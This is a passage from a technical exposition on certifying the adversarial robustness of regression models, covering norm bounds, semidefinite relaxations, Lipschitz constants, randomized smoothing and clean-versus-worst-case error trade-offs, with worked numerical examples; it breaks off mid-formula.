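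### Lower estimates and upper bounds

A certificate needs an upper bound on the norm, but the obvious ways to estimate a norm, like attacks, all approach it from below.

A natural search for the ∞→2 norm starts from a sign pattern s, computes z = Ws, and replaces s with the signs of Wᵀz. The change ‖Ws‖₂ never falls between steps, but the search can stop below the norm. In the running example, starting from s = (1, −1, −1, −1) gives z = (−2, 3) and Wᵀz = (7, −2, −2, −2), which has the same signs as s. The search therefore stops at √13 ≈ 3.61, although the norm is 5. With ε = 0.1 and a tolerance of 0.4, a user who treated this result as a certificate would calculate a maximum output change of 0.361 and approve the model, although its outputs can change by 0.5.

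Restarting from other patterns would soon find the worst one in this example. With hundreds of features, agreement among many restarts is evidence, but not proof, that no worse pattern exists.

The power method for the spectral norm, which repeatedly multiplies a trial perturbation by WᵀW, also gives lower bounds. Starting from (1, 0, 0, 0), it gives 3.162, 3.222 and 3.2254, all below the true 3.2257. Starting from (0, 1, −1, 0), it gives zero at every step. Guth and colleagues note that Boyd's 1974 extension of the method to p→q norms has no rigorous guarantee for matrices with mixed signs.

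A lower estimate of the norm can be turned into a certificate only with a proof of how far below the norm it can be. Guth and colleagues give such a proof for the 2→4 norm. Their method tries the input direction that W stretches most and each row of W as perturbations, and keeps the largest response per unit of budget. For a million-by-million matrix, they prove that the norm is at most 3.985 times this value. Multiplying the value by 3.985 therefore gives a sound upper bound, although it may be nearly four times the norm.

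The asymmetry has a basis in complexity theory. Proving that a norm is at least C takes only one perturbation, which can be checked with a single multiplication, but proving that it is at most C requires ruling out every pattern. Heilman, Jones and Malavolta (2026), in *Primal/Dual Method for the Grothendieck Constant*, note that deciding whether the ∞→1 norm is at most C is co-NP-hard, so in general there is probably no short proof. The distinction matters even within an exact search, where Márton and colleagues (2026) warn that using a heuristic lower estimate to skip patterns could discard the worst one.

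### Replacing signs with vectors

A semidefinite relaxation gives an upper bound on the ∞→2 norm by solving an easier problem whose maximum is at least as large.

1. Write the squared change as a sum over pairs of features. With A = WᵀW, ‖Ws‖₂² is the sum of Aᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ over all i and j.
2. Replace each sign sᵢ with a vector uᵢ of length 1, and each product sᵢsⱼ with uᵢ·uⱼ. Signs are the one-dimensional case, so the maximum can only stay the same or rise.
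3. Collect the products uᵢ·uⱼ in a d × d matrix X. Its diagonal entries are 1, and it is positive semidefinite, meaning that it is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues. Every such matrix comes from some set of vectors. The problem is now to maximise the sum of AᵢⱼXᵢⱼ, a linear function, over a convex set, and standard solvers can do this to any accuracy.
4. Take the square root of the maximum.

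Turning the vectors back into signs shows how loose the bound can be. Let g be a random vector with independent normal entries, and let sᵢ be the sign of g·uᵢ. The average of sᵢsⱼ is then (2/π) arcsin Xᵢⱼ. The power series of arcsin x is x plus higher powers with non-negative coefficients, and taking powers entry by entry keeps a matrix positive semidefinite, so the matrix with entries arcsin Xᵢⱼ − Xᵢⱼ is positive semidefinite. Because A is also positive semidefinite, Σ Aᵢⱼ arcsin Xᵢⱼ is at least Σ Aᵢⱼ Xᵢⱼ, and the average of ‖Ws‖₂² is at least 2/π times the relaxed maximum. Some sign pattern does at least as well as the average, so the true maximum is also at least 2/π times the relaxed one.

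The relaxation therefore overestimates the squared norm by a factor of at most π/2, and the norm by at most √(π/2) ≈ 1.253. Briët and colleagues attribute the algorithm to Nesterov and prove that no polynomial-time method can guarantee a smaller factor unless P = NP. If the bound exceeds the tolerance by more than 25.4%, some allowed perturbation breaks the tolerance, so the model can be rejected.

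A user can check the bound without trusting the solver. If D is a diagonal matrix and D − A is positive semidefinite, then ‖Ws‖₂² is at most the sum of D's diagonal entries for every sign pattern s, because each sᵢ² is 1. In the running example, the row sums of A are 13, 4, 4 and 4. With these on the diagonal of D, the quadratic form of D − A is the sum of Aᵢⱼ(xᵢ − xⱼ)² over pairs of features, which is never negative because A has no negative entries. The diagonal sums to 25, so the bound on the norm is √25 = 5, which equals the exact norm.

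### Cost and looseness

The row aggregate and √d times the spectral norm are also upper bounds on the ∞→2 norm, and the relaxation is never looser than either. Setting every diagonal entry of D to σ1² gives √d·σ1, so the optimal D gives a bound at least as tight. For the row aggregate, each output contributes ‖Σ Wₖᵢuᵢ‖² to the relaxed sum, and this is at most the square of that row's ℓ1 norm by the triangle inequality.

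| Model | Row aggregate | √d × spectral norm | Relaxation | True ∞→2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 5 | 6.45 | 5 | 5 |
| Rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) | 2.83 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Three pairwise differences | 3.46 | 3 | 3 | 2.83 |
| Running example and differences, on seven separate sensors | 6.08 | 8.53 | 5.83 | 5.74 |

The row aggregate takes one pass over the weights but can be too high by a factor of √m. The spectral bound requires a singular value decomposition and can be too high by a factor of √d. The relaxation's factor doesn't grow with the size of the model, but the computation it requires does. With 10,000 features, X has 100 million entries and takes 800 megabytes in double precision, before the solver even starts. It makes sense to compute the row and spectral bounds first, and to try the relaxation only if both exceed the tolerance and an attack search has not already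 found a violation.

### Grothendieck's inequality for the ∞→1 norm

The ∞→1 norm is the largest value of Σₖᵢ Wₖᵢtₖsᵢ over all choices of signs sᵢ for the inputs and tₖ for the outputs. Its relaxation replaces each sign with a unit vector. The argument for π/2 no longer applies, because the inputs and outputs have separate signs and W need not be positive semidefinite. Grothendieck proved in 1953 that the relaxed maximum is still at most a constant times the true one, with the same constant for matrices of every size. As Saha, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *New Lower and Upper Bounds for the Grothendieck Constant*, the smallest such constant, K_G, is the worst possible ratio between the two maxima.

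The exact value of K_G is unknown, and for decades the best bounds were about 1.677 and 1.782. In October 2026, Heilman and colleagues proved that it lies between 1.773 and 1.7799, using AI tools to find the constructions and to verify thousands of numerical inequalities. The relaxation therefore overestimates the norm by at most 78%. For the model with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), the ∞→1 norm is 2, but the relaxation gives 2√2 ≈ 2.83. It reaches this value when the two input vectors are perpendicular, so that their sum and difference both have length √2. The ∞→2 relaxation is exact for the same model.

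The search by Heilman and colleagues suggests that K_G is about 1.779, above their proven lower bound of 1.773. Proving a lower bound on K_G requires an example with a large relaxed maximum and a small ∞→1 norm, and therefore an upper bound on that norm. Heilman and colleagues could not certify such a bound for the best examples they found, so they used simpler ones.

### Rounding error

Even the spectral norm can only be computed approximately. Hendrickx and Olshevsky note that the time to reach a given relative accuracy grows only polynomially with the number of digits, but the last digits may err in either direction. A good singular value routine returns the singular values of a slightly different matrix, W + E. By the triangle inequality, the resulting error in the spectral norm is at most the spectral norm of E, which is usually a modest multiple of σ1 times the machine precision (about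 10⁻¹⁶ in double precision and 10⁻⁷ in single). This error is too small to matter for most tolerances, but a value even slightly below σ1 is not a proven bound. Truncating the value when printing it can introduce a much larger error. In the running example, σ1 = 3.225698…, so reporting it as 3.22 is unsound.

We can verify a bound by choosing a candidate L slightly above the computed value and proving that L² is at least the largest eigenvalue of WWᵀ. For the running example and L = 3.226, the matrix L²I − WWᵀ, where I is the identity, has diagonal entries 6.407 and 1.407 and off-diagonal entries −3. The diagonal entries and the determinant, about 9.015 − 9, are all positive, so 3.226 is a valid bound. For L = 3.225, the determinant is negative and the check fails.

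For a larger matrix, a program can compute an approximate triangular factor C with CCᵀ ≈ L²I − WWᵀ. Let R be the difference between the two sides, and let ρ be the largest row sum of absolute entries in R. Since CCᵀ is positive semidefinite whatever errors C contains, σ1² is at most L² + ρ. Interval arithmetic, which stores a lower and an upper limit for each number and rounds them outwards, gives a guaranteed upper bound on ρ. Saha and colleagues also used interval arithmetic to verify the inequalities behind their bounds on K_G.

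The relaxation needs a similar correction, because the solver's D may narrowly fail the test. If no eigenvalue of D − A is below −η, adding η to each diagonal entry of D makes it pass and raises the squared bound by dη. In exhaustive searches, rounding errors can build up over trillions of additions, so the 2025 program by Márton and colleagues accepts only integer weights. Users with decimal weights have to scale them to integers first.

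## Linear outputs on nonlinear features, and certificates from random sampling

Many models apply their weights to features computed from the raw input x, so the prediction is f(x) = Wφ(x) + b. The feature map φ may add squares of the inputs or consist of every layer of a neural network except the last. The norms of W alone then bound the effect of a change in the features, but not the effect of a change in x.

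Suppose a model has one raw input x, the features x and x², and a weight of 1 on each feature. If the features change by at most 0.1 in the ℓ2 norm, the prediction changes by at most 0.141. But at x = 10, raising the raw input by 0.1 raises the features by 0.1 and 2.01. The prediction then rises by 2.11, about 15 times as much as that bound.

The missing factor is L, the Lipschitz constant of φ, which is the largest factor by which φ can stretch a change in its input. If the raw input changes by at most ε, the prediction changes by at most εL‖W‖, where ‖W‖ is computed using the same norm on the features as L. The squared feature has no finite L over all inputs, because its slope grows with |x|. If both the clean and the altered input lie between −10 and 10, L is √401 ≈ 20.02 and the bound for ε = 0.1 is 2.83. This certificate covers only inputs in that range, where the largest change is only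 2.09.

Using the slope at the current input is more precise but unsound. The slope of the prediction at x = 10 is 21, so the estimated largest change is 2.1, slightly less than the true 2.11. *Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) makes the same point about worst-case losses when the data distribution shifts. Gradient estimates hold only as the budget tends to zero and are not upper bounds. Lipschitz bounds are sound and are tight for linear models, but they are often conservative for deep networks.

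### Why products of layer norms are loose

In a neural network, φ alternates between affine layers and activations, which are simple nonlinear functions applied to each unit. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) gives the standard bound on its Lipschitz constant. An affine layer's constant is the induced norm of its weights, and the constant of a composition is at most the product of the constants of its parts. The common activation ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, has constant 1, so the bound for a ReLU network is the product of its affine layers' norms. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes this as arguably the most popular bound for large networks, but one that can be overly conservative.

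The product is exact only if the direction that one layer stretches most arrives at the next layer as the direction which that layer stretches most. Take φ(x) = ReLU(Ax) with these weights:

```
A =   3   0        W =   1   0
      0   1              0   3
```

Both spectral norms are 3, so the product is 9. But A triples only the first coordinate, W triples only the second, and ReLU doesn't mix them. Each coordinate's change grows by a factor of at most 3, so the true constant is 3. If both 1s were zeros, the output would never change, but the product would still be 9.

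*Stable Rank Normalization for Improved Generalization in Neural Networks and GANs* (2019) likewise notes that the product is tight only when the layers' derivatives align. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) estimates the loss for random directions. Let u be the output direction of the change that one layer stretches most, and v the input direction that the next layer stretches most. An activation such as ReLU multiplies each unit's change by a factor between 0 and 1, so the overlap between u and v is largest when only the units where they agree in sign pass the change on. For random unit vectors with many entries, the absolute products |uᵢvᵢ| sum to about 2/π, and those units account for half of this, so the largest overlap is about 1/π.

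If each layer has one dominant singular value, every activation therefore lowers the constant by a factor of about π. With five linear layers and four activations, the product is about 97 times too high. But the directions in real networks are not independent, and the other singular values may be large. In the two-layer example, u and v do not overlap, and the smaller singular values alone keep the constant at 3.

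According to *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026), no efficient algorithm computes the Lipschitz constant of an arbitrary network. One alternative is to limit the norms during training, as *Successive Convexification* does by dividing each layer's weights by max(1, ‖W‖/c) after every update, which keeps the spectral norm at or below c. Rescaling alone makes the bound smaller but not tighter. In the two-layer example, the product of the norms remains three times the true constant for any c, because rescaling doesn't change the directions. If φ consists only of linear steps, such as standardising the inputs, the user can avoid this problem by multiplying the matrices and taking the norm of the result.

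### Errors in the features and in the readout

A theorem published in October 2026 covers errors in both the features and the final weights. Zhang, Chen and Liu (2026), in *HiER-BLS*, study broad learning systems, which compute many nonlinear features, often with random weights, and fit only the final linear layer, the readout, by ridge regression. Let a be the list of features at a given input. Suppose the error Δa has ℓ2 size at most η, and the error ΔW in the readout has spectral norm at most ω. The output changes by

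(W + ΔW)(a + Δa) − Wa = WΔa + ΔW(a + Δa),

and the triangle inequality bounds its ℓ2 size by

η‖W‖ + ω(‖a‖₂ + η).

Their version also divides by the square root of the number of outputs. When ω = 0, the bound is the usual spectral certificate. Otherwise it depends on the input, because an error in the weights changes the output more when the features are large. If we treat the running example as a readout with features (1, 1, 1, 1), η = 0.1 and ω = 0.01, the bound is 0.323 + 0.021 = 0.344.

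Ridge regression also gives a bound on ‖W‖ that can be computed before fitting the model. The ridge solution is the matrix of training targets multiplied by a matrix whose nonzero singular values are t/(t² + λ), where t runs over the positive singular values of the training features. Since (t − √λ)² is never negative, t/(t² + λ) is at most 1/(2√λ), so ‖W‖ is at most the spectral norm of the targets divided by 2√λ.

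This ceiling can be far above the actual norm. With λ = 1 and t = 100, the factor is 0.01, while the ceiling allows 0.5. For the handwritten-digit dataset MNIST, Zhang and colleagues use λ = 10⁻⁶ and 20 outputs in each encoded readout before pruning. Their formula gives a ceiling of at least 2,236 on the Frobenius norm. Once the weights have been computed, calculating ‖W‖ directly gives a bound at least as tight as the ceiling.

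The theorem takes η as given. Zhang and colleagues derive η from limits on the errors in the weights that compute the features, with the raw input fixed. Here the theorem covers faults such as limited precision in stored weights, but not altered inputs. To cover a raw-input budget of ε as well, the user needs to add εL to the feature error, which again requires a bound on L. Their experiments measured accuracy under random weight errors, so the results do not show how tight the bound is.

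### Averaging over noisy copies of the input

Randomized smoothing does not require the Lipschitz constant of φ. It adds random noise e to many copies of the input, runs the model on each, and combines the results. For regression, the simplest combination is the average, g(x) = mean of f(x + e). The noise is usually Gaussian, with standard deviation s in each input coordinate. The method uses only the model's outputs, so it works on networks too large for other proofs.

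Smoothing has no effect on a linear model:

g(x) = mean of (W(x + e) + b) = Wx + b + W × (mean of e) = f(x).

The last step requires only that the noise has mean zero. The smoothed model is the original model, so smoothing doesn't change the worst case under any budget. Averaging n samples adds an error with root mean square s‖W‖F/√n, which is 0.036 for the running example with s = 1 and 10,000 samples.

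Replacing the average with a median doesn't help. Adding δ to the input shifts every noisy prediction by exactly Wδ, so their mean, median, and trimmed mean all shift by Wδ too.

With nonlinear features, the average of Wφ(x + e) + b is W times the average of φ(x + e), plus b. Smoothing the output therefore only smooths the features, which can lower their Lipschitz constants. For example, a feature that jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold has no finite Lipschitz constant, but its smoothed version has a slope of at most 1/(s√(2π)), about 0.4/s.

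Smoothing a network usually requires training it on noisy inputs as well. According to *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026), this increases the computation needed for training and lowers accuracy on clean data. For a linear model with one output and a residual r, the mean of (r + w·e)² over the noise e is r² + s²‖w‖₂², so training on noisy inputs is ridge regression with λ = s². Any gain in robustness comes from the smaller weights, which the exact certificate already takes into account.

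For classifiers, the combination is a majority vote. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proves that smoothing a two-class linear classifier also returns the same classifier, and that the smoothing certificate is tight for it. Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If the score is M > 0, it stays positive under noise with probability p = Φ(M/(s‖w‖₂)). The noise level s cancels in the certified radius, sΦ⁻¹(p) = M/‖w‖₂, which is the exact radius.

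### Variance, slope and percentiles

In regression, the certificate depends on which statistics of the noisy predictions it uses. The simplest bound of Zhang and Frank uses only their variance C at the clean input. Let ρ be the probability density of the noisy input when its centre is x + δ, divided by the density when its centre is x. Under noise centred at x, ρ has mean 1 and mean square exp(‖δ‖₂²/s²). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

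g(x + δ) − g(x) = mean of (f − g(x))(ρ − 1) ≤ √C × √(exp(‖δ‖₂²/s²) − 1).

Setting the right-hand side equal to the tolerance τ gives a certified radius of s√ln(1 + τ²/C). For a linear model with one output, the noisy predictions have variance s²‖w‖₂², so the radius is

s√ln(1 + τ²/(s²‖w‖₂²)).

Since ln(1 + u) < u for every positive u, this radius is always smaller than the exact radius τ/‖w‖₂. The variance-only bound must hold for every function with the same variance, and the worst of these grows exponentially in the direction of δ.

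Zhang and Frank's stronger bound also uses G, the gradient of the smoothed model at x. Within radius R, the prediction changes by at most

R‖G‖₂ + √(C − s²‖G‖₂²) × √(exp(R²/s²) − 1 − R²/s²).

They prove that C is never less than s²‖G‖₂² and the two are equal only for an affine function. A linear model has G = w, so the square root containing C is zero and the bound becomes R‖w‖₂. Gradient information therefore gives the exact radius for a linear model if C and G are known exactly.

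In practice, the method estimates both from samples and uses an upper confidence limit for C. The table shows the certified radii for the sum model with ‖w‖₂ = 2 and τ = 1, for which the exact radius is 0.5. The last column assumes the correct gradient but a variance limit that is 2% too high.

| Noise level s | Variance only | Variance and gradient, exact values | Variance and gradient, variance 2% too high |
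|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.181 | 0.500 | 0.241 |
| 0.25 | 0.317 | 0.500 | 0.396 |
| 1 | 0.472 | 0.500 | 0.476 |

With 5,000 samples, 2% is only one standard error of the estimated variance, and a confidence limit usually allows for more. At low noise levels, the exponential factor magnifies this small excess. A larger s reduces the loss, and for a linear model it doesn't change the predictions, apart from sampling error. For a network, more noise can also blur the function the model is supposed to compute.

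Percentiles recover the exact radius for a linear model without a gradient. *Detection as Regression* (2020) takes the median of the noisy predictions, because extreme values can skew a mean, and bounds it with percentiles measured at the clean input x. The median at x + δ is at most the Φ(‖δ‖₂/s) quantile of the noisy predictions at x. For a linear model, this quantile is exactly ‖w‖₂‖δ‖₂ above the median at x. The variance-only bound is loose because it ignores the shape of the distribution, which the percentiles retain.

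### RS-Reg and its successors

Rekavandi, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2025), in *RS-Reg*, give a probabilistic guarantee for regression. The user chooses a tolerance for each output and a probability P. For every ℓ2 perturbation within the certified radius, each output of the model on a noisy input must stay within its tolerance of the target with probability at least P. If this happens with probability p at the clean input, the radius is

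s(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(P)),

or the smallest such value when there are several outputs. This theorem covers a single noisy prediction and makes no assumption about the model.

For the sum model with no residual, τ = 1, s = 0.25 and P = 0.8, p is 0.954 and the radius is 0.21. At s = 1, only 38% of the noisy predictions are acceptable, so there is no certificate. If p were known exactly, lowering s would bring the radius close to 0.5, but sampling can't establish that p is close enough to 1. At s = 0.05, even if all 10,000 samples are acceptable, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that p is at least 0.9997, which gives a radius of 0.13.

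The average needs a separate theorem because one extreme prediction can push it outside the tolerance. Rekavandi and colleagues assume known bounds on the outputs, which a linear model lacks unless the user clips its predictions. Their theorem also holds only as the number of samples approaches infinity. A "discounted" version holds for finite samples but allows a wider range of outputs.

They tested these certificates at 25 points of a sharply varying function of two inputs, with s = 0.23, a tolerance of 6, P = 0.8 and 10,000 samples. Averaging gave slightly larger radii than the unsmoothed model, but only where the theorem's assumptions held. The discounted radii were larger still, but the discount widened the tolerance from 6 to 15 or 18, so they are not directly comparable with the other radii.

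They also certified a network that estimates a camera's position from a photograph, using 120 images of one outdoor scene and a tolerance of 5 metres before the discount. Averaging reduced the position error but gave smaller certified radii than the unsmoothed model, mainly because the assumed output range was wide. They estimated p from 200 samples per image, with only 75% confidence.

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized α-Smoothing for Regression Models* (Rekavandi, Farokhi and colleagues) removes the need for output limits by discarding a share α of the predictions at each end before averaging. The result is acceptable whenever at most a share α of the predictions falls outside the tolerance. With 50 samples, each acceptable with probability 0.9, discarding 20% at each end raises the probability of an acceptable result to 0.99. For an ℓ∞ budget, the method divides the ℓ2 radius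 by √d, which is loose for models such as the single-sensor one.

Zhang and Frank compared their method with α-smoothing on two image tasks with 100 test images each. One network estimated the rotation of handwritten digits and the other estimated people's ages from photographs. For these tasks, Zhang and Frank also used the known limits on the outputs and the mean prediction. The table gives mean certified ℓ2 radii at each method's best noise level.

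| Task | Tolerance | With gradient | Without gradient | α-smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit rotation | 10 degrees | 0.210 | 0.090 | 0.120 |
| Age | 6 years | 2.152 | 1.651 | 0.817 |

α-smoothing certified no radius at all for 6 of the digits and 59 of the faces, although it gave the larger radius for 24 faces. The guarantees also differ. Zhang and Frank bound the change in the average prediction that the user would deploy, and their 90% is the statistical confidence in that bound. For α-smoothing, the 90% is the probability that a prediction is acceptable.

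On the digits at s = 0.5, Zhang and Frank also searched for attacks on the smoothed model. For the 82 images where the search found an attack within its limit, the perturbation averaged 3.4 times the certified radius. The search may have missed smaller attacks, so the certificates may be less loose than this ratio implies. But for two images the attack succeeded inside the certified radius, once at 0.39 times that radius. Zhang and Frank attribute these failures to sampling error. Their confidence intervals rely on a large-sample approximation, so they do not strictly guarantee the stated confidence for a finite number of samples.

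## When a correct certificate says little

A model that always predicts zero has a perfect certificate, however wrong its predictions are. In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) describe a classifier that assigns every input the same class with probability 0.75. It is certified at every point, whatever its accuracy. For this reason, Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, compare their classifiers' accuracy on clean data with published results before measuring robustness.

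### A comparison with the constant prediction

Three numbers show whether a model is still worth using under attack. E is the model's root mean square error on clean held-out data. C is the certificate ε‖W‖, in the norm for the chosen budget and error. T is the standard deviation of the targets, which is also the root mean square error of a model that always predicts the average target.

For one output, Ribeiro and Schön prove that the root mean square of the worst-case errors lies between √(E² + C²) and E + C. This gives a simple test:

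- If E + C is below T, the model beats the constant prediction even when an attacker alters every input.
- If √(E² + C²) is at least T, the constant prediction is at least as good under attack.
- Otherwise, the user can average the exact worst-case squared errors, (|r| + C)², over the same data and compare the result with T².

The first two comparisons also work for several outputs if all three numbers use ℓ2 sizes.

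Suppose the sum model receives four uncorrelated readings of variance 1, and its residuals are uncorrelated with the readings and have a root mean square of 0.5. T is then √4.25 ≈ 2.06. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, C is 0.4 and E + C is 0.9, which is below T, so the model remains useful. Under a budget of 0.5, C is 2 and √(E² + C²) equals T, so an attacker can remove all of the model's value.

Comparing C with E also helps. If C is a tenth of E, an attack can raise the root mean square error by at most 10%, and the user has more to gain from improving the fit than from shrinking the weights.

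### Many small changes at once

Suppose a model has 10,000 standardised, uncorrelated features, and every weight is 0.01 or −0.01. The weights have an ℓ2 norm of 1, so the predictions have a standard deviation of 1. The weights' ℓ1 norm is 100, so an attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01, which is 1% of each feature's standard deviation, can change a prediction by 1, as much as the predictions' standard deviation. Even if these are the true weights, the model is no better under attack than the constant prediction.

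Most changes of this size do far less damage:

| How the features change | Change in the prediction |
|---|---|
| Each by 0.01, with the signs that do the most damage | 1 |
| Each by 0.01, with independent random signs | about 0.01 |
| All up by 0.01, with 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative weights | 0 |
| All up by 0.01, with only positive weights | 1 |

Independent random changes nearly cancel. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that a sum of independent bounded terms is far from its mean, and here it gives a chance below one in 10²¹ that the changes move the prediction by 0.1 or more. With equal weights and independent errors, the certificate is too pessimistic by a factor of √d, or about 100 for 10,000 instruments. But a fault common to all the instruments, such as a drift with temperature, can produce the worst case without any attacker, as the last row of the table shows.

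The budget also looks different in the ℓ2 norm. Cullen and colleagues point out that a certified radius of 2 means little to a user who doesn't know how far apart the inputs are. In this example, two typical inputs are about 141 apart, and a perturbation of size 1 can move the prediction by one standard deviation.

Levene and Harris propose a measure for random faults. They repeatedly add Gaussian noise to each numeric feature, scaled to that feature's standard deviation, and leave categorical features unchanged. Their measure is the 95th percentile of the resulting mean squared error. For the model with 10,000 features, 1% noise raises the expected squared error by only 0.0001, whereas the worst case within the ℓ∞ budget raises it by at least 1. The measure is estimated from random samples, so it gives no guarantee against an attacker who chooses the signs.

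### Why more features can help or hurt

Ribeiro and Schön study how these quantities change as a model gains features. Their bounds imply that if the error on clean test data goes to zero, the worst-case error grows without limit exactly when ε‖w‖∗ does. In their example with many weak features, the best predictor meets this condition under an ℓ∞ budget. But a user has to fit the weights from data, so Ribeiro and Schön also study the minimum-ℓ2-norm interpolator.

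Without noise, the weights of the minimum-norm interpolator are the projection of the true weights onto the span of the n training inputs. If the inputs have no preferred direction, this span is a random n-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional feature space. The projection then multiplies the ℓ2 norm by about √(n/d), a factor that falls as features are added.

In experiments, the ℓ1 norm of the fitted weights doesn't fall as the number of features d grows. It stays near 0.8√n times the ℓ2 norm of the true weights for any d above the number of samples n, and this is conjectured to hold in general. The constant makes sense because the fitted weights behave like Gaussian numbers, whose mean absolute value is √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 times their root mean square. With 100 samples and true weights of ℓ2 norm 1, going from 1,000 to 100,000 features lowers the ℓ2 norm of the fitted weights from 0.32 to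 0.032 but leaves their ℓ1 norm near 8.

How these norms affect risk depends on the scale of the features. Dividing every feature by some factor multiplies the weights by the same factor, which has the same effect as enlarging the budget. Ribeiro and Schön consider dividing by √d, which keeps the typical ℓ2 size of an input constant as d grows, and by √(log d), which keeps its typical ℓ∞ size roughly constant.

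| Features divided by | ℓ2 norm of the weights as d grows | ℓ1 norm of the weights as d grows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | falls as 1/√d | stays constant |
| √(log d) | falls as √(log d / d) | grows as √(log d) |
| √d | approaches a constant | grows as √d |

The worst combination is an ℓ∞ attack on features divided by √d. Ribeiro and Schön call it mismatched because the inputs keep a constant ℓ2 size while the budget limits the perturbation's ℓ∞ size. They note that influential examples of adversarial vulnerability contain this mismatch, and that it often goes unstated.

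Another experiment used data where extra features do improve the predictions. Each feature was a noisy measurement of 20 hidden factors, with 200 training samples and a budget of 0.1. Once the model had more features than samples, adding more lowered both its clean error and its worst-case error under an ℓ2 budget. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the worst-case error grew in proportion to d with features divided by √d, and stayed roughly constant with features divided by √(log d).

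Ridge regression did not stop the ℓ1 norm from growing at any penalty strength. The lasso and ℓ∞ adversarial training did, but partly in a trivial way, by driving the weights to zero. This happened with the lasso for large d when the features were divided by √d and the penalty was fixed, and ℓ∞ adversarial training behaved very similarly. Adversarial training returns zero weights when its budget is above a cutoff, and that cutoff falls as the features shrink, so any fixed budget eventually exceeds it.

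### Fitting the noise

An attack with a fixed ℓ2 budget can also do more damage as the training set grows. In *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, Hao and Zhang (2024) study benign overfitting, in which a model fits noisy training data exactly and still predicts well on new data. They prove that the minimum-norm interpolator's clean error can go to zero while its worst-case error under any fixed ℓ2 budget goes to infinity, even when the true weights are small.

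For example, suppose a model has a million features of variance 0.00001 that are unrelated to the target, 1,000 training samples, and noise of variance 1 in the targets. The interpolator uses these tiny features to fit the noise. Restricted to these features, each training input has a squared length of about 10, and different inputs are almost perpendicular. The noise has a total squared size of about 1,000, so fitting it takes weights with a squared ℓ2 norm of about 1,000/10 = 100.

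On a new input, these weights add only 100 × 0.00001 = 0.001 to the mean squared error. But their ℓ2 norm is 10, so an ℓ2 budget of 0.1 lets an attacker move the prediction by 1, which is one standard deviation of the noise.

In general, the squared norm needed to fit the noise is about n times the noise variance, divided by the total variance of the features that absorb the noise. This formula also explains the behaviour Ribeiro and Schön found. With d features of variance 1, the total variance is d, so adding features reduces the norm. If the features are divided by √d, the total variance is 1 and the squared norm settles near n times the noise variance, plus a similar term for the signal, so adding training samples makes the model more sensitive.

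Without noise, the interpolator is a projection of the true weights, so its ℓ2 norm can't exceed theirs. With noise, Hao and Zhang prove that, under further conditions, no ridge penalty keeps the worst-case error bounded while the clean error falls about as fast as the interpolator's. A ridge model with bounded worst-case error may still have a clean error that goes to zero, but more slowly. If the features' variances or the true weights fall off quickly, a user can do well on both measures by dropping the minor features, but has to know where to set the cutoff.

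### The trade-off between clean and worst-case error

Even with unlimited data, the weights that predict best on clean inputs are usually not the best ones under attack. *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* (Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani, 2020) derives the exact trade-off for a simple model. The inputs are independent standard Gaussians, the target is a linear function of them plus Gaussian noise, and the attacker has an ℓ2 budget.

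Let θ₀ be the true weights. For any weights w, the clean mean squared error M is the noise variance plus ‖w − θ₀‖₂². By the earlier formula for Gaussian residuals, the worst-case mean squared error is

M + 2√(2/π) × ε‖w‖₂√M + ε²‖w‖₂².

Both errors depend only on the length of w and its distance from θ₀. Among all weights of a given length, those pointing in the direction of θ₀ are closest to it, so the best trade-offs all have the form w = kθ₀ with k between 0 and 1. For true weights of ℓ2 size 1, noise of variance 1 and a budget of 0.5, the errors are:

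| Share k of the true weights | Clean mean squared error | Worst-case mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.05 |
| 0.75 | 1.06 | 1.82 |
| 0.52 | 1.23 | 1.76 |
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The true weights do slightly worse under this attack than a model that always predicts zero. Shrinking them by a quarter raises the clean error by 6% and lowers the worst-case error by 11%. Below about k = 0.52, further shrinking increases both errors, even though the certificate keeps improving.

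Javanmard and colleagues prove that adversarial training can reach every point on this trade-off curve as the number of samples per feature grows, if the user chooses the right training budget. With fewer samples than features, a small or moderate training budget may lower the clean error too, because it limits weights that would otherwise fit noise. With ten samples per feature, the clean error barely changes at very small training budgets, then rises as the budget grows. Their simulations, some with 1,000 features, closely match the theory.

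The shape of the curve depends on the assumption that all input directions are alike. *Robust Linear Regression* (2023) extends the analysis to inputs with any covariance and to other attack norms. It also finds cases where the true weights fail under small perturbations.

### From known data to unseen inputs

A bound on the prediction error at a new input needs the unknown residual there, so the user has to add a statistical argument.

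The simplest guarantee for future inputs uses data that played no part in fitting or choosing the model. Suppose that |r| + C is within the tolerance for 900 of 1,000 such samples. Hoeffding's inequality then gives 95% confidence that the same is true of at least 86% of future inputs from the same distribution. Mangal and colleagues apply this reasoning to classifiers, using the share of held-out inputs that a model classifies correctly and with a certificate to obtain a lower bound on its accuracy under any attack within the budget.

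Sabanayagam, Tsuchida and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression*, derive a bound from the training data instead. Bayesian regression starts with a prior distribution over the weights and uses the data to turn it into a posterior distribution. They define a robust posterior by multiplying the prior probability of each set of weights by exp(−worst-case loss), where the loss uses (|r| + ε‖w‖₂)². With probability at least 1 − β over the training data, the average worst-case loss on new data is at most the sum of three parts:

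1. a term that measures how well the model fits the training data and how far the posterior has moved from the prior;
2. ln(1/β)/n;
3. a term for the variability of the loss, s²/(2(1 − c)).

For equal training and test budgets, the constants in the third term are

c = 2 × prior variance × (Q + ε²) / noise variance,

s² = 2(c(d − 1) + 1 + Q‖θ₀‖₂² / noise variance),

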